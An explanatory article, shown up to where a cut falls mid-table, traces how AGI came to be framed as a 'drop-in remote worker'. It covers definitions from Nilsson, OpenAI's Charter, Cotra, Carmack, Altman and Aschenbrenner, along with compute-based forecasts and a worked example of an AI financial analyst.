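# The drop-in remote worker: how AGI came to be described as an AI colleague

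## What a drop-in remote worker is

A drop-in remote worker is an AI system that a company could hire as it would a person who works from home. It would go through onboarding like a human hire, spending its first weeks learning how the firm, team and project work. It would message colleagues, use the firm's software, and work alone for weeks at a time to finish a large project. Leopold Aschenbrenner defined the phrase this way in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length essay on the future of AI, and thought such a system plausible by 2027.

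Aschenbrenner meant the drop-in remote worker as a picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level ability across many kinds of work. The picture is appealing because it replaces an abstract question about intelligence with one an ordinary manager could answer, which is whether the system could do the job they advertised.

### The terms around it

A large language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise text. In a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the user types a message, the language model answers, and nothing more happens until the user types again. Aschenbrenner compared the ChatGPT of 2024 to a person shut in a box whom you can text.

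An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples, all with little or no human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has nearly the same definition and adds that an agent makes plans and copes with uncertain outcomes. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) sets four conditions: the user supplies a goal instead of a task, the system picks its own tools, it keeps track of its progress between steps, and it delivers finished work without anyone stepping in midway. According to the same study, large software vendors were already reporting agents of this sort in office work in 2024. A drop-in remote worker is therefore a kind of agent, but an agent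 can meet all four conditions without having learned anything about the firm that uses it.

Definitions of AGI differ. The *International AI Safety Report* defines it as AI that equals or outperforms humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that last months. METR's definition is close to that of the remote worker but stricter about the length of projects, since Aschenbrenner spoke of weeks rather than months.

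The related term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effect on the world. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that is good only at something narrow, such as designing scientific experiments, might do that without being AGI. But one condition that Karnofsky thought would probably be enough resembles a workforce of AI employees. Under this condition, AI systems perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that account for most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of its wages.

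An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a named milestone. Forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. AI reaches that milestone when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* instead collects AGI dates from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. Two AGI forecasts can differ by years just because the forecasters had different milestones in mind, so it matters whether "drop-in remote worker" has a definite meaning.

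### A financial analyst's first month

Suppose a company that makes hospital beds wants a financial analyst who works from home. Every month the analyst compares spending with the budget and explains the gaps to the finance director, and once a year the analyst builds the next year's budget. The company has an undocumented habit of booking freight invoices a month late, so a busy month of shipping shows up in the following month's costs.

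| | Chatbot | Tool-using agent | Drop-in remote worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Day 1:** explain why costs went over budget in April | The director pastes in the figures. The chatbot points to freight and lists general reasons why freight costs rise. | The agent opens the ledger, runs the comparison and delivers a finished report. It wrongly blames higher freight prices. | The AI reads the team's documents and old messages, joins the weekly call, and asks a bookkeeper why freight does not match the shipping records. The report comes later. |
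| **Day 5:** rerun the analysis with corrected figures | The director pastes in everything again and explains about the invoices. | The agent gets freight right, because the director has added a note about late invoices to its instructions. | The AI gets freight right from the bookkeeper's answer, and warns the director that a large May shipment will land in June. |
| **Day 30:** build next year's budget | The chatbot suggests a template and checks formulas. | The agent builds the spreadsheet in stages that the director sets and checks. A person collects estimates from the departments. | The director assigns the project in a sentence. The AI chases department heads for estimates, trims those that its records show to be too hopeful, and returns three weeks later with a budget. |

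Real products fall between these columns, and an agent that keeps good notes is already partway to the right-hand one. On day 1 the agent may look better than the drop-in worker, because it delivers a report while the drop-in worker is still reading. Aschenbrenner made the same observation about people, writing that a smart new hire is of little use five minutes after arriving but quite useful a month in. Many hires take longer. Holloway's *Onboarding Remote Employees*, a guide for managers, describes a typical plan in which the newcomer spends the first 30 days learning, the next 30 contributing and the last 30 becoming independent. An AI that took charge of the whole budget on day 30 would be ahead of most human hires, and one that needed until day 90 could still count as a drop-in worker.

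Anyone who describes AGI in this way makes four separate claims. An AI could bear out some of them and not others.

### Paid work as the yardstick

This description measures an AI's ability by the paid work it can do. That is a poor measure of AGI if an AI could do the analyst's job and most other remote jobs as well as people do, yet lack something central to the general intelligence that people mean by AGI. It is also a poor measure if an AI could have that intelligence and still fail at the jobs.

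Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) assessed OpenAI's earlier definition of AGI, which relies on economic value, in *Position*, a paper that sorts AI systems into levels of AGI. They liked that the definition looks only at performance and offers something to measure. But they noted that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined price, and that an AI produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, which law or custom may prevent. They therefore proposed counting what a system could do, whether or not it is deployed. In this sense, the analyst's job is automatable as soon as an AI could do it at an acceptable cost, even if it hasn't been automated because the company's auditors insist on a human.

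Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make a more thorough objection in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they measure it with tests of ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also starts from a list of human cognitive abilities instead of a list of jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that economic value is a poor sign of general intelligence, because the iPhone has earned billions without having any. This is a strong argument against definitions based on earnings, such as the threshold of $100 billion in profit that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. It is a weaker argument against the remote worker definition, because an iPhone could not do the analyst's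 job. A job-based test can still mislead if it covers too few jobs, since an AI that could do only the analyst's work would not be generally intelligent.

### A computer as the only channel

The second claim is that all the work passes through a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that has studied the economic consequences of automating remote work, defines it as work that a person can do entirely from home with digital tools, a computer and an internet connection. The claim holds for the analyst if the ledger, calls, questions and finished budget all travel over the network, but not if the job includes counting beds in the warehouse at the end of the year, even though that takes one day out of 250.

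Some cognitive jobs can't be done remotely, though Aschenbrenner treated "all cognitive jobs" and all jobs that people could do remotely as the same set. A building inspector's judgement is cognitive, for example, but the inspector still has to climb onto the roof. There are therefore fewer fully remote jobs than jobs that consist mostly of thinking, and someone has to check each of a job's duties to tell which kind it is.

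The AI must also be able to use a computer as a person does. Aschenbrenner listed joining video calls, emailing people, reading shared documents and working in the firm's apps, and considered this perhaps the most straightforward of the missing pieces. In late 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues still found that weak visual reasoning limited what agents could do in complex digital environments. A company can often avoid this problem by connecting the AI directly to its ledger, bypassing the screens that people use. But someone has to build and maintain that connection, which makes the AI less of a drop-in worker.

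### Learning the job after it arrives

Developers cannot train a model in advance on the bed maker's late invoices, so an AI that fits the description has to learn the particular job after it starts. Aschenbrenner called this "the onboarding problem". He thought developers might solve it with very long context, which would let a model take in many company documents and messages at once.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They argue that models use long context, a form of working memory, to make up for missing long-term memory, and that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on their tests of storing new long-term memories, a condition they liken to amnesia. Newer models have since been released, but the distinction still matters because a company could easily mistake a system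 that stores and retrieves records well for one that learns.

A simple comparison would distinguish the two. On day 30, the company gives the budget both to the AI that has been there for a month and to a fresh copy of the same model with the same company documents. If the experienced AI does clearly better, and its lead has grown by day 60, it has learned from doing the job. If the two do equally well, the documents account for its performance. In a middle case, the AI writes its own notes and works better with them. The finance director might be content with that. It is harder to say whether this is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience on the job. That probably depends on how much of the job can be written down.

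Learning also depends on recognising what you haven't understood. Morris and colleagues include the ability to learn new tasks and the ability to recognise when to ask a person for help among the prerequisites for generality. In the example, the worker saves the April report by asking the bookkeeper a question.

### No need to reorganise the firm

The word "drop-in" expresses the last claim. Aschenbrenner expected the AI systems that came before the remote worker to require a lot of "schlep", tedious effort to change workflows and build infrastructure. The remote worker would need far less, because firms already know how to take on a new colleague. The bed maker's case supports the claim if the company gives the AI an account, a manager and a place in the weekly call, changes nothing else, and gets its budget. The claim is false if the company first has to rewrite its procedures, tidy up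 its ledger or appoint someone to check the AI's work at every stage. The arrangement in the middle column of the table already fails this test, because the director is writing notes and dividing the project into steps.

Whether an AI can drop into a job also depends on how its colleagues respond to it. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said that many people there connect their ChatGPT to Slack, the company's messaging system. Their coworkers really dislike it when somebody's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would happily do if the person asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression of one company, and it concerns personal assistants; people might be more patient with an AI that had its own job. Still, a remote analyst spends much of the month asking other people for numbers. If department heads ignore those requests when an AI sends them, the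 company will have to change something, however capable the AI is.

A firm might also choose to reorganise when it does not have to. The company designed the analyst's job for one person working about 40 hours a week, and an AI that could read every invoice overnight may be worth more in a different arrangement. This possibility doesn't refute the claim, but it makes it less important, because the easiest way to start using an AI may not be the most valuable.

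### What the description leaves out

The description deliberately excludes physical work, so even a perfect drop-in remote worker could do a hospital's accounts but couldn't turn a patient over in bed. Aschenbrenner granted that the first AGIs might be unable to walk around the office or make coffee, and that robotics might take longer. Morris and colleagues agree that physical skill should not be a requirement, though it makes a system more general. But one test of general intelligence that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed is working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical tasks out of AGI and use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

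The AI doesn't have to be conscious either. Morris and colleagues exclude consciousness because scientists have no agreed method for telling whether a machine has it, so nobody could apply a definition that required it. Karnofsky also set consciousness and emotions aside for transformative AI, because he was interested in AI's impact on the world.

A drop-in remote worker also doesn't have to think like a human. If the budget is sound, the finance director need not care whether the AI worked out the freight figure as an accountant would or tried ten thousand spreadsheets. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, test abilities separately so that a strength in one cannot hide a weakness in another, and they call such workarounds "capability contortions". The two views differ less on longer projects, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect workarounds for missing memory to fail over days or weeks,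 which is how long the analyst has to build the budget.

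## How AGI came to be defined by jobs, then by jobs done at a computer

The drop-in remote worker combines two older ideas. The first is that a machine has human-level intelligence when it can do the work that people do for pay. AI researchers have written versions of this since at least 2005, and the early ones covered roofing and dishwashing as well as accounting. The second idea, which spread mostly between 2020 and 2023, is that the machine only has to do work that can be done at a computer. This made the target much easier to reach.

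### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor and one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in a 2005 magazine article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines did acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes the passage along with Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs, which includes financial examiner, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, home health aide and roofer's helper. Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them.

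Nilsson meant his test to replace the one that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) explains that the Turing test is about emulating a person, while Nilsson cared about whether a system could do the useful and important things that people do. For example, making typing mistakes on purpose may help a program do better on Turing's test, but it does not help the program do a job such as accounting.

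The employment test also had an economic motive. In a history of AI, Nilsson (2010) discussed two researchers, Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, who rejected the Turing test as a measure of progress. They also rejected human-level AI as a goal, because programs already beat people in many areas and "there is no shortage of humans". Nilsson answered that researchers would pursue it anyway, partly to understand the brain and partly because AI systems might one day be cheaper to employ than people. The employment test therefore measured the ability he expected businesses to pay for.

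AI can pass the test without anyone losing a job. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes how the requirement changes within Nilsson's article. Nilsson first requires programs to perform human jobs, but later requires only that people be able to automate them, in part because many of today's jobs will disappear for other reasons, as making buggy whips did. In the terms used earlier, Nilsson ended up asking whether jobs were automatable. Morris and colleagues took much the same position on deployment 18 years after Nilsson's article.

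Nilsson's 2005 article also called for general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn and be taught to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do. Nilsson did not want researchers to pass by writing a separate program for each job. A challenge Nilsson posed in 1996 is closer still to the drop-in worker. A robot had to run errands in a typical office building not specially equipped for robots. It had to perform, or learn from instruction, any task people might reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, including tasks its programmers had not anticipated. It also had to stay on the job for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming.

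This 1996 description contains two of the four claims in the modern one, that the worker learns the job after it arrives and that the workplace does not change to suit it. But Nilsson's worker had a body, and his later essay *The Future of Work* still described the goal as automating all the tasks that humans can perform, "cognitive as well as physical".

Other researchers took up the test by name. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) reported on a workshop that had tried to draw a roadmap to AGI. They thought human intelligence was too varied for a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of AGI, so they quoted Nilsson's article and adopted its aim as their practical goal. Their milestones, however, followed a child's mental development from birth to adulthood rather than a series of jobs.

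MIRI leaned towards the employment test as its working definition of AGI. It described the test as apparently the hardest of four. The others were holding a conversation that fools judges, making coffee in an unfamiliar house and earning a university degree as a robot student. To make the test more exact, it suggested listing the economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a commercial driver's licence.

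Taken literally, the employment test requires a machine to match a whole workforce. MIRI conceded that this was "a bit 'unfair'", because probably no human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each one, and that an AGI, which needs no sleep and forgets little, could train itself much faster. Hendrycks and colleagues later chose instead to leave specialised know-how out of their tests, because they wanted to define "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

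A machine can also do one job in a way that shows little about its ability at others. MIRI's example was Google's driverless car. Google made the problem easier by mapping almost every road in advance, but an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken such a car as a sign of AGI, since it has to act quickly in an unpredictable world. The example supports Nilsson's choice to count jobs across the economy instead of relying on one impressive job.

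### From human professions to "economically valuable work"

Nilsson's fraction can rise gradually from zero to one, so a forecaster who wants to give a date has to choose a threshold. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom chose one for a survey of AI experts that they published in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives their definition of "high-level machine intelligence" as AI able to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". Such wording is common in expert surveys, but it doesn't specify whether an AI performing surgery, for example, should be compared with a typical surgeon or a typical adult attempting surgery. Presumably the experts assumed the first, since the second would make the test very easy for skilled work.

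The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed this up as a wish to make machines smarter than people. On a web page headed *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI itself described AGI in similar terms, without reference to work, as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans".

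*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions of AGI, gives the Charter's definition only partial marks for breadth, autonomy and comparison with humans. The definition compares AI with workers in an occupation, but it does not specify which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, what the work may cost or how long it may take. It begins with "highly autonomous", but a reader cannot tell whether that means a day without supervision or a year.

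"Most" can mean several things. Suppose the hospital-bed company from the earlier example has 200 employees, and an AI can do all of the office jobs and none of the others.

| | Factory, warehouse and delivery | Offices | Share the AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employees** | 130 | 70 | 35% |
| **Annual pay** | $5.85 million | $6.65 million | 53% |
| **Different job titles** | 12 | 30 | 71% |

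An AI could do most of a company's work when measured by pay or by job title, but not when measured by number of employees. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, measures by pay. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), he would say that transformative AI had arrived once AI agents could get themselves hired for half of all jobs, weighted by money. Karnofsky's condition allowed either most jobs or most wages, and the Charter does not specify a measure.

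"Most" also depends on the year. If it refers to the work that people are paid for at the time, the standard rises as AI improves, because people leave the tasks that machines have taken over and find paid work in the ones that remain. OpenAI could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs at, say, 2018, but an old list can mislead too. Two centuries ago most people worked on farms, and machines that are not generally intelligent now do most of what those people did by hand.

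The Charter's plural "systems" creates another loophole, because a thousand separate programs, each good at one occupation, could together satisfy the definition. MIRI had imagined a similar product, a "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs into one. It said the bundle would not have general intelligence, because it might be unable to apply what it learned in one field to another or to handle a problem its builders had not foreseen. Nilsson's call for educable systems also rules out the bundle, and a company that wanted to hire one new colleague would notice the difference.

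"Outperform" sets a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's "at least as well as", and *Pathways to AGI* notes that the route to AGI could differ depending on whether AI must match people or exceed them. The bar also depends on which people AI is compared with. If the average analyst's budget forecasts miss by 4% and the best analyst's miss by 2%, an AI that misses by 3% outperforms the average analyst but not the best one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists a stricter milestone that requires AI to at least equal the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

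Employers care about price as well as quality. The finance director might prefer an AI that misses by 5% if it costs $50 and finishes overnight. The company is better off using it, even though it is no more accurate than the analyst. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* includes lower cost in its general description of economic definitions, but the Charter does not mention cost. The Charter also does not specify whether the human competitor may use AI. If so, the competitor improves with every new model, and an AI working alone has to beat a person using the same AI.

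The phrase "economically valuable" limits what counts as work. A nanny's care for a child has a price, but a parent's care for the same child usually doesn't. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* presents arguments for and against this criterion. The argument for it is that AGI matters because of its effect on work, so a definition based on replacing workers measures something society cares about. The argument against it is that a system may replace a worker because it is cheap and easy to copy, even if it comes nowhere near human cognition. Both can be right, because a definition can help predict wages without being useful for comparing minds.

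*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a study of the assumptions behind definitions of AGI, calls the definition in OpenAI's Charter perhaps the most explicit about its values. But the definition does not specify whether physical work counts. Read literally, it includes jobs such as packing beds into lorries, because that work is economically valuable. If "most work" is measured by the number of people doing it, software without robots may never outperform people at most work. Someone who reads "work" as office work can declare success much sooner.

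### The definition enters a contract

These ambiguities had commercial consequences, because OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, made some of their rights toward each other depend on AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes press reports from December 2024 of a 2023 agreement between the two companies, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. If those reports are accurate, the agreement defined AGI very differently from the Charter.

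A profit threshold appeals to lawyers because profits, unlike general intelligence, appear in audited accounts. But a product can earn billions without being intelligent, as Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out, using the iPhone as an example. An AI that could do every job might also earn its developer little if several rivals had equally good systems and kept cutting their prices. The accounting is complicated too, because the reported wording concerns profits that the systems *can* generate, which somebody would have to estimate before the money came in.

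In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Experts can consider evidence that a profit figure doesn't reflect, such as how much supervision a system needs. They would still have had to decide what "most" and "outperform" mean, and two reasonable panels could have reached different conclusions about the same system.

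Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their ties. In April 2026 they changed their terms, which left plenty of room for new partnerships, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*. In July, Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported a further revision in which Microsoft gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft's exclusive rights were to last until AGI. Now that those rights have ended, that part of the agreement no longer depends on how AGI is defined.

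OpenAI has also given AGI less prominence in its public statements. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a set of principles that, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), give less attention to a future AGI and more to present questions of power. OpenAI did not withdraw the earlier definition, and the Charter was still on its website in June.

### From any job to any job at a computer

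None of these definitions expressly limits the work to a computer. Adding that limit would leave only about a third of Nilsson's 22 sample jobs. A person could plausibly do about seven of them from home: programmer, proofreader, paralegal, financial examiner, geographer, marriage counsellor and, apart from visits to venues, meeting planner. At least nine need hands or a physical presence, among them dishwasher, security guard and small engine repairer. The others, such as receptionist and lodging manager, are mixed.

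*Unsocial Intelligence* treats the choice of whether AGI must have a body as a judgement about which tasks are valuable. Leaving out the body changes the definition of AGI, whatever the reason, so a forecast for one definition does not apply to the other.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave an early and influential description of an AI remote worker in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". The report estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, using the human brain and evolution as reference points. Cotra's example of such an AI was a "virtual professional", a program that could do roughly all the economically productive work that an educated person could do remotely from a computer with an internet connection.

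Cotra used the virtual professional to illustrate transformative AI, not to define AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* therefore groups her forecast with those that depend on large, measurable effects on the world instead of a threshold of ability. But if a program confined to a computer could transform the economy, AGI forecasters also had a reason to care when it would arrive, even if capable robots came later.

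John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, turned the example into something closer to a product. He founded Keen Technologies to develop AGI. In the summer of 2022, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected AGI to become a "universal remote worker", which would do the tasks that employees do through a computer (Dallas Innovates, *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup*, 2022).

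Carmack explained the idea in an interview early the next year, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*. Carmack argued that the pandemic had shown people could do more than anyone thought through Zoom, email and chat alone, and that a large fraction of the world's economic value could run through those channels. Software could already imitate a face, a voice or a written message, so an artificial agent that behaved like a person could work through the same channels. Carmack suggested that in ten years customers might rent "universal remote employees" from the cloud as they rent computing power, asking for "five Franks today and 10 Amys" and assigning them to jobs.

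This differs from Aschenbrenner's picture, in which the AI becomes useful after some weeks at one company. Franks hired for the day would not have a month to learn about late freight invoices, so either their work would have to need little local knowledge, or they would have to bring that knowledge from an earlier assignment. Carmack recognised that AI had an "oracular amount of knowledge" but did not yet have, as a coworker does, a continuing stream of experience to learn from.

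In a well-known forecast, Carmack put the chance of "clear signs of life" from AGI at perhaps 60% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. The milestone was a being running on computers that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious, though Carmack added that it might not yet have a large economic impact. Carmack separately described remote employees as a possible use of AGI, the "most prosaic, mundane, most banal" one. The 60% was therefore not an estimate of the chance of having remote AI workers by 2030.

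Altman used the remote worker to define AGI in an interview at a summit held by the venture capital firm Greylock. The investor Hoffman published part of the interview in *AI for the Next Era*. A podcast listing on Chartable dates the recording to August 2022, the month Dallas Innovates reported Carmack's remark. According to the video summary in Video Highlight's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman said that people caused confusion by using different definitions of AGI. For him it meant the equivalent of a median human whom you could hire as a coworker, and who could do anything you would be happy for a remote coworker to do. Some press reports wrongly place this definition on the Lex Fridman podcast, where Carmack had spoken.

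Altman's definition sets a lower bar than the Charter's in two ways. His AI coworker only has to equal an ordinary person, whereas the Charter's systems have to outperform people, and it never has to do physical work. The bar is higher in another way, because a single system has to be able to do anything a remote colleague might, so a bundle of narrow programs would struggle to qualify. Altman also expected AI to go well beyond this level and add to scientific knowledge. In the same interview, he said he thought the most common mistake was to assume it never would.

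The word "median" drew criticism a year later, when a magazine profile repeated it. Lifeboat Foundation's *OpenAI CEO says hiring AGI as a co-worker is a possibility* (2023), a repost of a news story from that October, reports that critics called the comparison reductive of human intelligence and thought it implied that AGI would replace people of middling skill. They objected mainly to how the head of an AI company talked about people, which doesn't settle whether the definition works.

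In *OpenAI's Purpose is to Build AGI, and What That Means*, Miessler raised a problem with the definition. The median IQ is 100, and Miessler thought a competent coworker in demanding fields such as programming or law would need an IQ nearer 120. IQ is a rough guide to who can do a job, but the problem is real. The median human knows almost no law, so an AI that was no better at law would be useless to a law firm.

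Miessler's own reading avoids this problem by treating "median" as the ability the coworker starts with, and emphasising that you can hire the coworker to learn anything. An ordinary person can become good at many jobs with enough training. The definition becomes much more demanding when it depends on learning, because a model that has memorised a great deal of law would not meet it if it could not learn a new job. Miessler's reading also shows how easily the restriction to computer work is forgotten, since the list of things the coworker might do includes "assembling things", which a remote coworker cannot do.

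### Influence and resemblance

There is direct evidence that Nilsson's test influenced later work. Adams and colleagues quoted the 2005 article and adopted its goal, MIRI provisionally adopted the test, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson cited Nilsson in *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay on the economics of human-like AI.

The link from Nilsson to the Charter is weaker. By 2018 the employment test was familiar to people who thought about AGI, and OpenAI credits feedback from many people inside and outside the company. Either fact could help explain how OpenAI borrowed the idea, but neither shows that it did. The two definitions also differ more than they might if one came directly from the other, since Nilsson asked for educable systems that did jobs acceptably and OpenAI asked for autonomous ones that did them better than people. Later surveys of AGI definitions, such as *Unsocial Intelligence*,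 discuss the two together because they are alike.

Carmack and Altman knew each other. Some years before 2022, Altman had invited Carmack to a conference where, as Carmack told Dallas Innovates, Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever tried to recruit him. Sutskever later gave him a reading list of about 40 research papers. Carmack and Altman then publicly described AGI as a remote worker at nearly the same time. One may have got the idea from the other, or from Cotra, but Carmack credits neither Altman nor Cotra with it in his interviews, and the summary of Altman's answer to Hoffman doesn't include a source for the idea.

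They may have arrived at it separately. By August 2022, people who ran technology companies had spent two years working with colleagues they saw only on a screen, and could easily imagine that one of them was a machine. Carmack made this connection explicitly. But remote work during the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation, because people worked remotely before 2020 and Cotra's example dates from the pandemic's first year.

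When offices closed in 2020 because of the pandemic, companies found that much of their work could continue through a computer. But many of the employees who went home had already learned their jobs in person, and they knew whom to ask when a figure looked wrong. Their success shows that a computer can be enough for someone who already knows the firm, but it is weaker evidence that a newcomer, human or AI, could learn the firm remotely.

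## The 2024 argument for an AI new hire by 2027

Carmack and Altman described AGI as a remote worker in 2022, but they didn't work out in detail when a company could hire one. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was starting an investment firm, tried to in June 2024. He argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI models might well be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027, and that believing this only required trusting "straight lines on a graph". In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) credits the essay with influencing many people's thinking about AI timelines, including Harris's own.

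Aschenbrenner measured how fast the computing power behind AI models was growing and used this to estimate how intelligent they would be by the end of 2027. He also listed the changes that would let an intelligent chatbot work as a colleague. The measurements are fairly good, but making the AI employable would depend mostly on the listed changes.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner counted growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A 100-fold increase is two OOMs, and a threefold increase is about half of one. Developers can train a model with more computing power or find better algorithms that get the same result from less. He combined both kinds of improvement into one measure, "effective compute", in which their OOMs add. A lab with ten times the computing power and algorithms ten times as efficient gains one OOM from each, for 100 times the effective compute.

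| OOMs of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019 to 2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing power** | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| **Algorithmic efficiency** | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| **Effective compute** | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

Epoch AI's estimates implied that OpenAI used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2. Algorithmic progress was harder to measure because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods. Aschenbrenner relied partly on image recognition, where the computation needed for a given accuracy fell by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI estimated the same rate for language models, but with less certainty. Aschenbrenner thought computing power would very likely grow by another two orders of magnitude by 2027, which would take a cluster of chips costing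 tens of billions of dollars. He thought growth of three orders of magnitude was plausible, at a cost of $100 billion or more.

Five OOMs is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a lab with that much more effective compute could train an equally good model in about a minute.

His best guess of five OOMs is one OOM, or a factor of ten, higher than his trend lines suggest. He put the long-run growth of computing power and of algorithmic efficiency at about half an OOM a year each, which adds up to one OOM a year, or four in four years. To reach five, either computing power has to grow faster than its trend, or the count has to start in 2022, when OpenAI reportedly finished GPT-4's main training run.

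Aschenbrenner then translated effective compute into intelligence by comparing models with schoolchildren. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could string a few plausible sentences together, and GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil. GPT-4 wrote code and beat most high school students on exams, so he likened it to a smart high school student. About five OOMs had taken models from preschool to the end of high school, so he reasoned that another five would probably take them past people with PhDs. He called the comparison highly imperfect but thought it informative.

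### From chatbot to coworker

A model as clever as someone with a PhD is still only a chatbot if it can only answer messages. "Unhobbling" is Aschenbrenner's word for changes that let a trained model use ability it already has. For example, early language models had to answer a maths problem immediately, without working through it. They did much better when users let them write out their working, although the underlying model was no cleverer.

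His best evidence for unhobbling came from METR's tests of AI agents. The bare GPT-4 model completed 5% of the tasks. The version OpenAI released, which had further training, completed 20%. With better training, tools, and software to organise its work, the figure rose to nearly 40%. The underlying model was the same throughout, so the improvement can't have come from a bigger one.

Aschenbrenner thought that three more changes would produce the drop-in remote worker.

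**Onboarding.** The model would learn about the firm through a very long context, which is the text it can consider at once. The maximum had already grown from about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given a dictionary and teaching materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, Gemini learned to translate into it about as well as a person could from the same materials. This is impressive, but those materials were written to teach the language. Few firms have similar materials about themselves, and people disagree about whether an AI can learn a job without them.

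The model would do days' or weeks' worth of thinking on a problem instead of a few minutes' worth. AI researchers call this using more "test-time compute", which is computation used when a model answers rather than during training.

**Using a computer.** In 2024 developers were giving models single tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. Aschenbrenner expected that models able to process images as well as text would soon learn to use the whole computer as a person does. A model that can open every program isn't much help if it loses track of its task after ten minutes, and he noted that computer use would be most useful together with longer thinking.

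### How many tokens make a month of work

Aschenbrenner measured longer thinking in tokens, treating each token as a word of a person's inner monologue. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, which makes a working week 100 × 60 × 40 = 240,000 tokens. The table applies his assumptions to different lengths of time, including the three weeks that the analyst in the earlier example spends on next year's budget.

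| Working time | Tokens | His description |
|---|---|---|
| **3 minutes** | 300 | Hundreds: "a few minutes", ChatGPT in 2024 |
| **Half an hour** | 3,000 | Thousands |
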